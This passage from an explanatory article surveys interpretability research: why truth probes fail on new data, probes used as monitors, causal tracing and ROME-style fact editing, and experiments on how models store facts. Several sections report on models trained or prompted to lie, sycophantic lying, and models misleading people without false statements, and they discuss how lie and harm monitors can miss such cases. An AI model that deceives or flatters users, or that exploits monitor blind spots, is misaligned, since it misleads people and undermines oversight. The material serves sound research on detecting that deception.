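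The standard for success was fairly lenient: the new category only had to beat the old one. In Llama 3.1 8B, the new category ranked first among all the options in only 31.1% of cases, up from 1.0% before the edit. By contrast, edits to Othello-GPT's board usually got the whole set of legal moves right.

Some edits also changed related answers. When Sakata and colleagues changed only the country of the city of Tiberias in Llama 3.1 8B, from Israel to Morocco, the model also favoured Northern Africa over Western Asia and Africa over Asia. But when they tried to move places to another continent in this way, the continent changed in 63% of cases and the country in only 30%, so the model can't always have inferred the new continent from the new country.

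A map learned in one domain often still decoded facts in another, but edits based on it worked much less well, and almost never worked for some pairs of domains. High decoding accuracy in a new domain is therefore weak evidence that the same direction will control the model's answers there.

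## Why truth probes fail on new data

A truth probe is a classifier trained to predict from a language model's activations whether a statement is true. This is harder than predicting the state of one square on an Othello board, because a statement can be about anything and take any form. Researchers hope to use these probes to detect when a model lies or makes something up. In published tests, most do well on statements like those in their training data and much worse on other kinds.

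### Building a truth probe

Researchers train a truth probe like any other probe, using statements labelled true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country". They usually take the activation at the last token, since activations at earlier tokens don't depend on the words that follow.

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published an early truth probe in 2023. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes it as a small network with three hidden layers, trained on five topics and tested on a sixth. A probe that had only memorised facts about cities would fail such a test. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the method for a larger model, LLaMA 30b, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). Their probes correctly classified 81–83% of statements about general science without having been trained on any.

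Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, did without labels. They answered each question with both "Yes" and "No" and searched for a direction that gives the two versions opposite verdicts. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's probabilities that the "Yes" version and the "No" version are true, training minimises

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

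The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1, and the second rules out the easy solution of setting both to 0.5. Truth meets these conditions, but so does any other property that exactly one of the two versions has. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk et al., 2025) cites later findings that the method could pick out negated sentences instead of true ones.

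In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) made the strongest early claim, concluding from probes and interventions that sufficiently large models represent the truth of statements linearly.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest why a model might learn to distinguish true statements from false ones. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, a model that can tell whether earlier statements are true will predict later ones better. They trained a one-layer transformer on data with this pattern. It first memorised individual facts and only much later separated true from false statements along a direction in its internal representations. A signal that develops this way may partly reflect the kind of text the model is reading.

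### Negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann next tested their probes on negated statements. They turned "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" and reversed the label.

| Layer (of 60) | Original science statements | Negated, with no negations in training | Negated, with some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
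| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

For the last column, the training data included the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies. The probes had trained on the facts in the test and on examples of how "not" reverses a label, yet they did only slightly better than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that accompanies truth only in ordinary affirmative statements.

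Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that models do represent truth, but along two directions. They approximate the activation for a statement as

a = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction t_G always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and the opposite way in negated ones.

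This equation can explain accuracies below 50%. In affirmative statements, true and false differ along t_G + t_P, so a probe trained only on those will roughly use that sum as its weights. A true negated statement then gets the score

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a combination of two directions, t_G, which separates true from false in both affirmative and negated statements, and t_P, which reverses when a statement is negated. On negated statements, the probe still works if t_G is longer, does no better than chance if the two are equally long, and gets the answers backwards if t_P is longer. Training on both kinds of statement makes it possible to isolate t_G. Bürger and colleagues report that a classifier built this way correctly classified 94% of simple statements and 95% of more complex lies that a model told in realistic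 scenarios.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the analysis at every layer. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 means every true statement scores above every false one, and 0 means the reverse. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on affirmative statements in layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0 on negated ones. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. In the middle layers, t_G became dominant and the probes began to work on negated statements too.

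Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two directions as a stage in the model's processing. This fits the formula well but does not fully explain the original failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann used some of the last layers of their model. They also used a different model and type of probe.

Researchers still disagree about how many directions are involved. According to *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), one is enough in Qwen2.5-1.5B for facts the model knows. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) examined 16 models and found that the directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites.

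### Other tasks and other wording

Probes can also detect errors in a model's own answers. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that how well a probe does this depends heavily on which token it reads. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the signal is strongest at "Hartford", the token that determines whether the answer is right. The table gives AUROC for detecting Mistral-7b-instruct's errors.

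| Method | Trivia | Resolving pronouns | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method using only the model's outputs | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Probe at the last token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Orgad and colleagues then trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. Most scores were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence for a general truth signal. The probes rarely did better than a baseline that needs no probe and uses only the probability the model assigned to its own answer. The scoring also counted a probe that got everything backwards as a success. Probes did transfer between some tasks that need similar skills, such as different datasets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have many skill-specific signals for truth.

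Dubanowska and colleagues studied detectors of hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements in a model's output. On the RAGTruth benchmark, which combines three tasks, LLaMA-2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its responses when writing from structured data, 52% when answering questions and 46% when summarising. A leading detector, ReDeEP, had an AUROC of 0.73 overall but only 0.40, 0.64 and 0.58 on the separate tasks, in that order. The overall score can be higher than all three because ranking structured-data responses above the rest raises it. A rule that flags every structured-data response and nothing else scored 0.71.

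Linear probes also did poorly on new data. One scored 0.80 on RAGTruth but 0.51 on SQuAD, another question-answering dataset. Dubanowska and colleagues also found that a probe could identify the structured-data task perfectly from the activations, so a detector could easily be recognising the prompt's format.

In all these tests, researchers trained a probe on one kind of data and tested it on another. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, instead trained new probes on each kind. They added typos to statements, negated them, translated them into French and Spanish, or changed the word order to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. To measure how unfamiliar the result was to the model, they used perplexity:

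perplexity = exp(−average of ln P(token | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. Probes became worse at separating true statements from false ones as perplexity rose, in all four model families and on all four datasets tested. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, AUROC on simple unaltered statements was at least 0.96. By a standardised measure, the decline was about four times as steep on MMLU, a set of exam questions, as on the simple statements.

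A mismatch between training and test wording cannot explain this drop in separability, because the probes were trained on the altered statements. Haller and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's own representations. Asking the model directly whether a statement was true also worked less well as perplexity rose, which supports their explanation. Some alterations may also remove the information itself, for instance if a typo makes a city's name unrecognisable. But separability also fell on questions the model had answered correctly in their original form.

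Poulis and colleagues found that truth probes generalised worse as statements took more steps to check. The truth of "The city of Paris is in France" became decodable in early to middle layers, while the truth of sums, or of statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", became decodable in much later layers. Telling the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the direction the probes found, and could improve generalisation between factual tasks.

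### Flattery

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others and on most existing tests of honesty. However, they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user.

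To produce such cases, the team asked the model science and maths questions, then asked again with a message from a supposed expert who favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to that answer, the team counted the switch as a lie. Some of these switches may not have been lies, because an expert's opinion is a reason to reconsider. If the model had really changed its assessment, a truth probe should not flag the new answer.

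The probes also scored about 0.55 when the prompt instructed the model to pretend to be dishonest. This test counted a true statement as a lie because it went against what the user expected, so a probe for literal truth should fail it.

Ying and colleagues could predict how well a probe would transfer by comparing its weights w_A with the weights w_B of a probe trained on the new data:

similarity = w_A·Σw_B / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B))

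Σ is the covariance matrix of the new activations, so directions in which they vary a lot get more weight. Suppose w_A = (1, 3) and w_B = (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine similarity is −0.8, so they point in nearly opposite directions. If the activations have variance 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and the two are uncorrelated, the similarity weighted by Σ is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or about 0.83.

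This measure explained 98% of the variance in transfer scores, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. That is less surprising than it sounds, because the formula also gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new data, and a probe that agrees with a working probe will also work. Calculating the measure also requires w_B, which is trained on labels from the new data, so researchers cannot use it to predict failure on unlabeled data.

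### Better training data

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for misleading cues in the data used to train earlier probes. They had models play 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as a normal assistant. In the easier version of the test, false answers followed a prompt to play the character and true ones followed the normal prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. In the harder version, both kinds of answer followed the character's prompt.

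Another test separated truth from instruction-following. The model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The probe had to rank the correct answer, "(13)", above "[11]", even though only "[11]" followed the formatting instruction.

Bürger, who had proposed the two truth directions, was one of the researchers. The team evaluated eight earlier probes, including one from Cooney and colleagues (2026), in *Did you lie?*, that asks the model whether it has just lied and reads the activation at its reply. These are some of the AUROC scores for Llama 3.3 70B:

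| Training data for the probe | Characters, different prompts | Characters, same prompt | Wrong answer obeys the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
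| The team's new mixture | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The new mixture contains simple facts, their negations, and questions where the prompt asks for a wrong answer. Each of those questions appears with both answers, labelled by whether they are factually correct, so the true answer is no longer the one that follows the prompt. The perfect score in the last column is therefore expected. The result for the characters is more impressive, because the training data covered only city locations, Spanish words and chemical symbols.

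von Klinski and colleagues expect further misleading cues to turn up. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed this obedience test and two similar ones almost perfectly, but scored 0.171 on the characters with the same prompt.

Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, changed the labels instead. They added the word "True" or "False" after each of a model's answers and trained a probe to predict whether that word was appropriate. With c = +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and t = +1 for "True" and −1 for "False", the label is

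z = c × t

All four combinations are equally common, so neither the answer nor the added word predicts z by itself. These probes, trained on trivia questions, beat ordinary ones in five of six tests on other datasets. For Gemma-2-2b-it, AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.74 on one dataset and from 0.54 to 0.65 on another. The two types of probe also use different tokens, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement.

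The new labels do not remove every shortcut. If 70% of short answers are correct and 70% of long ones are wrong, a probe can accept "True" after short answers and "False" after long ones and be right 70% of the time. Bhandari and colleagues also found that probes with hidden layers usually did better than linear ones, and inferred that a single direction misses part of the signal for correctness. But z, like the colour of a disc in Othello-GPT, is a product, in this case of correctness and t. A linear probe cannot multiply the two, so hidden layers could help even if the model stored correctness along a single direction.

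### Is there a general representation of truth?

Truth probes may score near chance on new datasets because models have no general representation of truth, and every probe relies on something that only correlates with it. The probe from von Klinski and colleagues is evidence against this explanation, because a superficial cue learned from statements about cities and chemical symbols would be unlikely to also work on a flat-earther's claims.

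Another possibility is that models represent truth in several ways. Orgad and colleagues take this view. Ying and colleagues propose a spectrum of truth directions, from those specific to one kind of statement to fully general ones. Their main evidence for general directions is that a probe trained on all their datasets did well on every one, including sycophantic lying.

That result is also compatible with entirely separate representations. Suppose a model records the truth of factual statements in one number, x, and the honesty of its replies to users in another, y, and that each number is 0 when the other is in use. A probe that computes x + y would classify both kinds of statement correctly but fail on a third kind that the model records elsewhere. To show that a direction is general, researchers have to test it on kinds of statement that they left out of the probe's training data.

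Steering experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct support the same conclusion. When Ying and colleagues pushed the model's activations along directions specific to one kind of statement, the odds of the correct answer over a wrong one rose by about 5% on average, while pushing along the general direction lowered them by about 7%. They suggest that the general direction might be a combination of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the model's answers.

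Poor training data is the best-supported explanation for the failures on negation and role-play, since better data largely fixed both. It may explain much of the rest too. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes on more than 40 datasets in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, and these generalised much better than probes trained on one dataset. But Haller and colleagues' results suggest that a model can fail to recognise a fact in unfamiliar wording, and better training data for the probe cannot fix that. It is unclear whether poor data also explains the failures on sycophantic lying, because probes did well only after training on examples of it.

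### What a truth probe reads and what changes the answer

Even a probe that generalised perfectly might detect something the model does not use. In the experiment described at the start, Tiwari and colleagues tested Bürger and colleagues' truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Few of the features most aligned with the probe were also among those that most affected the model's answers. Ablating the features in both groups flipped more answers than ablating the probe's other features.

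In one test with 800 statements, a model told to deceive was right 40% of the time. Ablating shared features changed 86 of its answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, but this did not make the model more honest, as its accuracy did not improve. Tiwari and colleagues explain that the shared features provide evidence for answering "True", so removing them pushes the model towards "False" whatever the facts are.

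Ablating the features that ranked high only for the probe shifted the probe's score by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features, but it affected the model's answers less. One reason is that a feature can have a large weight in the probe but rarely be active. The 16 features selected by both weight and activity flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 with the largest weights.

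### Probes as monitors

A monitor only has to raise the alarm at the right times, so it can use any signal that reliably accompanies the problem, whether or not the model uses that signal. Google DeepMind's probe for harmful requests was nearly perfect even on unfamiliar jailbreaks, although nobody had explained how the model detects harm. Linear probes also take little compute, because the model already computes its activations and the probe adds little more than one weighted sum per token.

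A monitor has to combine the many scores from a long conversation into one. A plain average can hide a short dangerous passage. If 20 tokens score 5 and the other 1,980 score 0, the average is only 0.05. According to *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, McKenzie and colleagues' probes for high-stakes conversations and Kramár and colleagues' probes for Google's Gemini models combine scores with attention or with rules based on the highest scores.

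Taking the maximum avoids this but produces more false alarms in long texts. If one harmless token in 100,000 crosses the threshold at random, the false-alarm rate is about 1% for 1,000-token conversations and 63% for 100,000-token ones. Developers therefore have to measure error rates on conversations as long as the ones their users have.

Evaluations of probes also have to account for how rare the problem is, which AUROC does not reflect. Suppose 100 conversations in a million are dangerous, and a probe catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would raise about 10,090 alarms, of which 90 would be real. That is too many false alarms to block users automatically, but the probe would be valuable as a first filter, because a slower and more accurate check would have to examine only about 1% of conversations.

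Lie monitors are harder to test, because researchers must first establish that the model believes the opposite of what it says. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to lie and used the models' written reasoning to check what they believed. They compared two kinds of probe, a classifier based on output probabilities, and another model that read the reasoning. In a test of prompted lies across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four methods tended to work better on the more capable models.

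Both probes and the probability classifier did much worse on the models trained to lie. Only the model that read the reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 82%. This was partly because the team had selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs. *Did you lie?* concludes that existing detectors cannot support confident claims that a model is lying, though they may be useful alongside other methods.

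A probe's error rate on its training data is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on new data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) tests lie probes on types of lie left out of training, and developers could do the same before relying on a probe. They also need to repeat the tests whenever they train the model further. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of Llama-3.3-70B, but only 0.62 in the version trained as an assistant.

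Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could reliably mislead people without saying anything false. Even a perfect truth probe would not flag those statements.

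## Where a fact is stored and whether editing it there works

A truth probe reads a signal that accompanies true statements in general. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked instead for the weights that make a language model continue "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They treated a fact as a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (its city) and an object (Seattle), and wanted to find where the model stores the link between them and rewrite it there.

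### Causal tracing

Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that runs the model on the same prompt in three ways:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting values of the subject's tokens, so the model loses information about the subject and will probably answer wrongly.
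3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer, and let the rest of the computation proceed.

The effect of that activation is

indirect effect = P(right answer, restored run) − P(right answer, corrupted run)

A later study, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), gives an example in which noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one activation raised it to 0.4, the indirect effect would be 0.399. Repeating this for every token and layer maps where the information passes through the model.

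Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring activations helped in the last layers at the end of the prompt, as expected, since the model is about to answer there. It also helped in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, where restoring a single activation recovered up to 8.7 points. Restoring only the MLPs' contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

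In a further test, Meng and colleagues held the MLPs at their corrupted values. Restoring activations in the lowest layers then had no effect, so those activations matter only because later MLPs process them. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers look up the subject's properties when the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies those properties to the end of the prompt.

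### An MLP layer as a memory

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) had already suggested how an MLP could look something up. In the formula W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, each neuron's weights in W₁ are its key, which detects a pattern in the input. Its weights in W₂ are its value, which the neuron adds to the residual stream when the pattern occurs.

Meng and colleagues used a version of this idea that does not depend on single neurons. For them, the key k is the whole list of neuron activations at the subject's last token, and the value is Wk, where W stands for W₂. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they need a matrix Ŵ that returns a new value v\* for the Space Needle's key k\* and otherwise changes as little as possible. The solution is

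Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The symbols mean the following:

- k\* is the list of neuron activations at the end of "Space Needle", averaged over several texts that end with the name.
- v\* is a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. The researchers find it by gradient search, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "The Space Needle is a".
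- C records which neurons tend to be active together in ordinary text, estimated from Wikipedia. Multiplying by its inverse steers the change away from patterns that many other keys share.
- Λ is the difference between the new value and the old one, scaled so that Ŵk\* equals v\* exactly.

The superscript T turns a column into a row. A column multiplied by a row gives a matrix of rank one, so Meng and colleagues named the method Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this rank-one structure to identify which layer someone has edited.

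A small example with invented numbers shows what the edit does to other facts. Let a value consist of two numbers, one for Seattle and one for Paris, and let C be the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. The Space Needle has the key (1, 0), the old value (1, 0) and the new value (0, 1), so Λ is (−1, 1). For any other key k, the output changes by

Ŵk − Wk = Λ × (k\* · k)

Suppose Pike Place Market, which is also in Seattle, has the key (0.2, 1) and the value (1, 0). After the edit, its value is (0.8, 0.2), so the model still outputs Seattle. If its key had been (0.6, 1), its value would have become (0.4, 0.6), and the model would have output Paris for the market too.

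Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. They counted an edit as successful if the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. Essentially 100% of edits succeeded with the original wording and 96.4% with a paraphrase. For similar subjects whose answer should not change, the model gave the right answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also reached 100% on the original wording, but only 40.4% on the similar subjects.

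The edits also affected the model's free writing. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he "was known for inventing the first vaccine". But each edit works in only one direction. An edit that places the Space Needle in Paris does not make the model name it when someone asks for a landmark in Paris.

Edits generalised best when made in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, where tracing had found the strongest effects. Meng and colleagues took this match as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

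### Good places to edit that tracing did not find

The match was between averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues checked it for each fact separately. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, an edit should work better at layers where that fact has a large tracing effect. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, answered correctly, and edited each with ROME at nine different layers. They then calculated how much of the variation in success they could predict:

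| Information used for the prediction | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect at the edited layer | 1.6% |
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

At layer 6, which is usually the one edited in this model, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). Tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet edits at layer 6 achieved 99% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability.

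Edits scored above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of connection between tracing and editing success when they scored paraphrases and similar subjects, and when they erased or strengthened facts instead of replacing them. The relationship was strongest when they made the editing task resemble tracing by adding the same noise to the subject, but even then tracing explained only about 3% more of the variance than the choice of layer did. They tested short factual prompts on two models with at most six billion parameters each.

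An edit can work at a layer where tracing doesn't locate the fact, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Suppose the MLPs in layers 16 to 18 add 3 to the score of "Seattle", and layer 6 adds nothing to the score of any city. Restoring those layers 16 to 18 brings the answer back, so tracing locates the fact there. An edit at layer 6 that adds 10 to the score of "Paris" still changes the answer, although layer 6 never stored the fact. ROME searches for a vector that produces the new answer, and it can find one at a layer that contributed nothing to the old answer.

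Hase and colleagues offer a hypothesis that they did not test: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They call this surprising because later layers depend on earlier ones, and shuffling layers freely damages a model.

A successful edit at a layer is therefore poor evidence that the model stored the fact there. Tracing still gave a useful result, since ROME works better on average at the subject's last token than elsewhere. But Barez and colleagues warn that models can process the same information in many places, so a component with a strong effect may be only a small part of the mechanism. Shone and Dunlap's neuron experiments support this, since making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons.

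### Paraphrases and repeated edits

ROME's nearly perfect scores also depended on how researchers tested it. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six editing methods to correct questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had answered wrongly. When the edited model had to answer as it would for a user, it was right 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in earlier reports.

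Earlier tests helped the model in two ways that no user could. They replaced each token it generated with the correct one before the model generated the next, and they cut off its answer at the length of the correct answer. The table compares the results of a refined version of ROME on Llama-3-8b under the old scoring and the realistic scoring.

| Test | Old scoring | Realistic scoring |
|---|---|---|
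| One edit, original question | 98.7% | 69.1% |
| One edit, paraphrased question | 86.5% | 57.0% |
| 1,000 edits in a row, original questions | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 edits in a row, unrelated questions | 2.0% | 0.0% |

Part of the drop for single edits occurs because the model keeps generating text after it has answered. In one comparison, letting an edited model finish its answer instead of cutting it off lowered the score from 95.4% to 47.8%. Some models kept repeating the right name, which is a fault but does not show that the edit failed to insert the fact. Others then added false information.

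The collapse after 1,000 edits is more serious, because the model also lost facts that nobody had tried to change. The Pike Place Market example suggests how this can happen. One edit that shifts the market's value by 0.2 is harmless, but three such edits would make the model place the market in Paris. Yang and colleagues made 100 edits in batches of 20 with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads each edit over several layers, and later batches quickly undid earlier ones. Of the six methods, a form of fine-tuning held up best over 1,000 edits, but it averaged only 40.5% across three models.

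### Negations and implied facts

A model that has learned a new fact should not give the new answer when the prompt is negated. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested this with edits such as changing the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. After 2,000 edits with MEMIT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the new answer to 98.2% of the original prompts on one dataset, but also to 69.4% of the prompts when they ended in "is not". Eight other methods had similar problems on this dataset and two more. On a fourth, MEMIT gave the new answer to only 6.2% of negated prompts, so edited models do not always ignore the negation. Unedited models may also ignore "not", and only the excess over their error rate would be due to editing.

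These methods are likely to cause such errors because they change what an MLP adds at "Darrieux", and a transformer's activation at that token cannot depend on later words. The edited layer therefore pushes equally towards "English" whether the next words are "is" or "is not", and later layers have to correct for this when they are "is not".

Liu and colleagues also asked edited models to judge whether statements of the new fact were true or false, instead of completing them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, edited with MEMIT, completed 93.4% of prompts with the new answer, but its judgments of the same statements were right only 37.3% of the time.

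An edit should also change the facts that follow from it. If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model should also place it in France, but its height should stay the same. Researchers call these consequences ripple effects, and *ChainEdit* (2025) describes those that require logical inference as the hardest. *SUIT* (2025) tested 100 single edits about well-known subjects. On facts that follow logically from the edit, accuracy was 19% for MEMIT, 21% for the newer method AlphaEdit and 26% for the paper's own method.

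According to Barez and colleagues, AlphaEdit and other recent methods cause far fewer side effects than ROME and MEMIT did. The same test supports this, since AlphaEdit scored 100% on preserving other facts and MEMIT scored 7%. Preserving other facts is evidently a separate problem from getting the model to draw the right conclusions from a new one.

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) tested typical editing methods on facts related to the edited one. The edited models updated about 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed. About 64.7% of the related facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong.

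### A hundred thousand invented people

Editing experiments start with a trained model, and nobody knows exactly which texts it learned a given fact from. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by training models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, giving the person's date and city of birth, university, subject, employer and city of work. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on the other half, whose biographies the models had also read.

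When each person had one biography, with the sentences always in the same order, the model learned the text almost perfectly. It predicted the first token of each detail with over 99% accuracy. It also learned to answer the questions used in fine-tuning. Yet it answered only 9.7% of the questions about the other people. Varying the biographies solved the problem:

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about the other people |
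|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One wording, in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, in the standard order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

Without variety, more training did not help much. Accuracy stayed low even when a model with 682 million parameters, more than five times as many as the original, was trained on each biography 1,350 times.

To find out what the varied texts had changed, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes on the models' last layer. One kind of probe was trained to predict all six details in a biography from the activation just before each detail. In the model trained on one biography per person, the probes' accuracy for the employer was only about 2% until the token immediately before the employer's name, where it rose to nearly 100%. In the model trained on five varied biographies per person, a probe could identify the employer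 almost perfectly before the text had given any of the six details.

The model with single biographies could predict a person's employer from the details that always came before it, without linking the employer to the name. The 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 birth cities make over 13 million combinations for 100,000 people, so the date and city together identify nearly everyone. A question that contains only the name provides none of these earlier details. This explanation also fits the exception, since the model answered 33% of questions about birth dates, the one detail that always came directly after the name.

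A second kind of probe read the activation after the name alone, without a biography. Its accuracy closely tracked how many questions the model could answer after fine-tuning. These probes were not purely linear, because training them also slightly adjusted the model's token embeddings. They also do not test by intervention whether the model uses what they find. But Allen-Zhu and Li controlled the training texts, so they could show that variety in those texts changed both what a probe could read from the name and what the model could answer. This is the clearest evidence that how a model stores a fact determines whether it can use the fact later.

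Using causal tracing, Meng and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL retrieves facts at the end of the subject's name, but that model was trained on varied web text. The biography result suggests that a model trained on only one description of a person may have little to retrieve at the name, even if it can reproduce the description. Running causal tracing on biography models trained on single and varied descriptions would test this.

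Only some people need varied biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each and fine-tuned the model only on questions about these new people. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. The model had apparently learned from the new people's biographies to attach details to names. General text from books and Wikipedia did not have this effect.

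Mixing questions about half of the people into the original training also helped, giving 86.6% accuracy on the other half with only one biography each. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend that developers include more questions in pretraining and have a small model rewrite rare but important texts in several ways, because fine-tuning often comes too late to repair how a model has stored a fact.

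## Facts that models store but do not reliably state

Allen-Zhu and Li wrote the biographies their models trained on, so they knew which facts each model's training data contained. Researchers rarely know this about a commercial model. If such a model gives a wrong answer, it may never have stored the fact (an encoding failure), or it may have stored the fact and failed to produce it (a recall failure). To tell the two apart, researchers need evidence of storage other than a correct answer.

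### Ranking the right answer first

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, look for this evidence in how a model ranks possible answers. For one question, they define knowledge as

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

External scores, which come from the model's output, include the probability that the model generates the answer and the probability that it replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the model's activations after it has read the question and a candidate answer. If K is higher with the probe than with every external score, Gekhman and colleagues say the model has hidden knowledge.

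In one example, Gemma-2-9B had to name the company that makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name "B58" with a BMW engine. The table shows one right answer and four wrong ones, and leaves out a second right answer, "Volvo", for simplicity.

| Candidate | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
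| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 0/4 | 3/4 | 4/4 |

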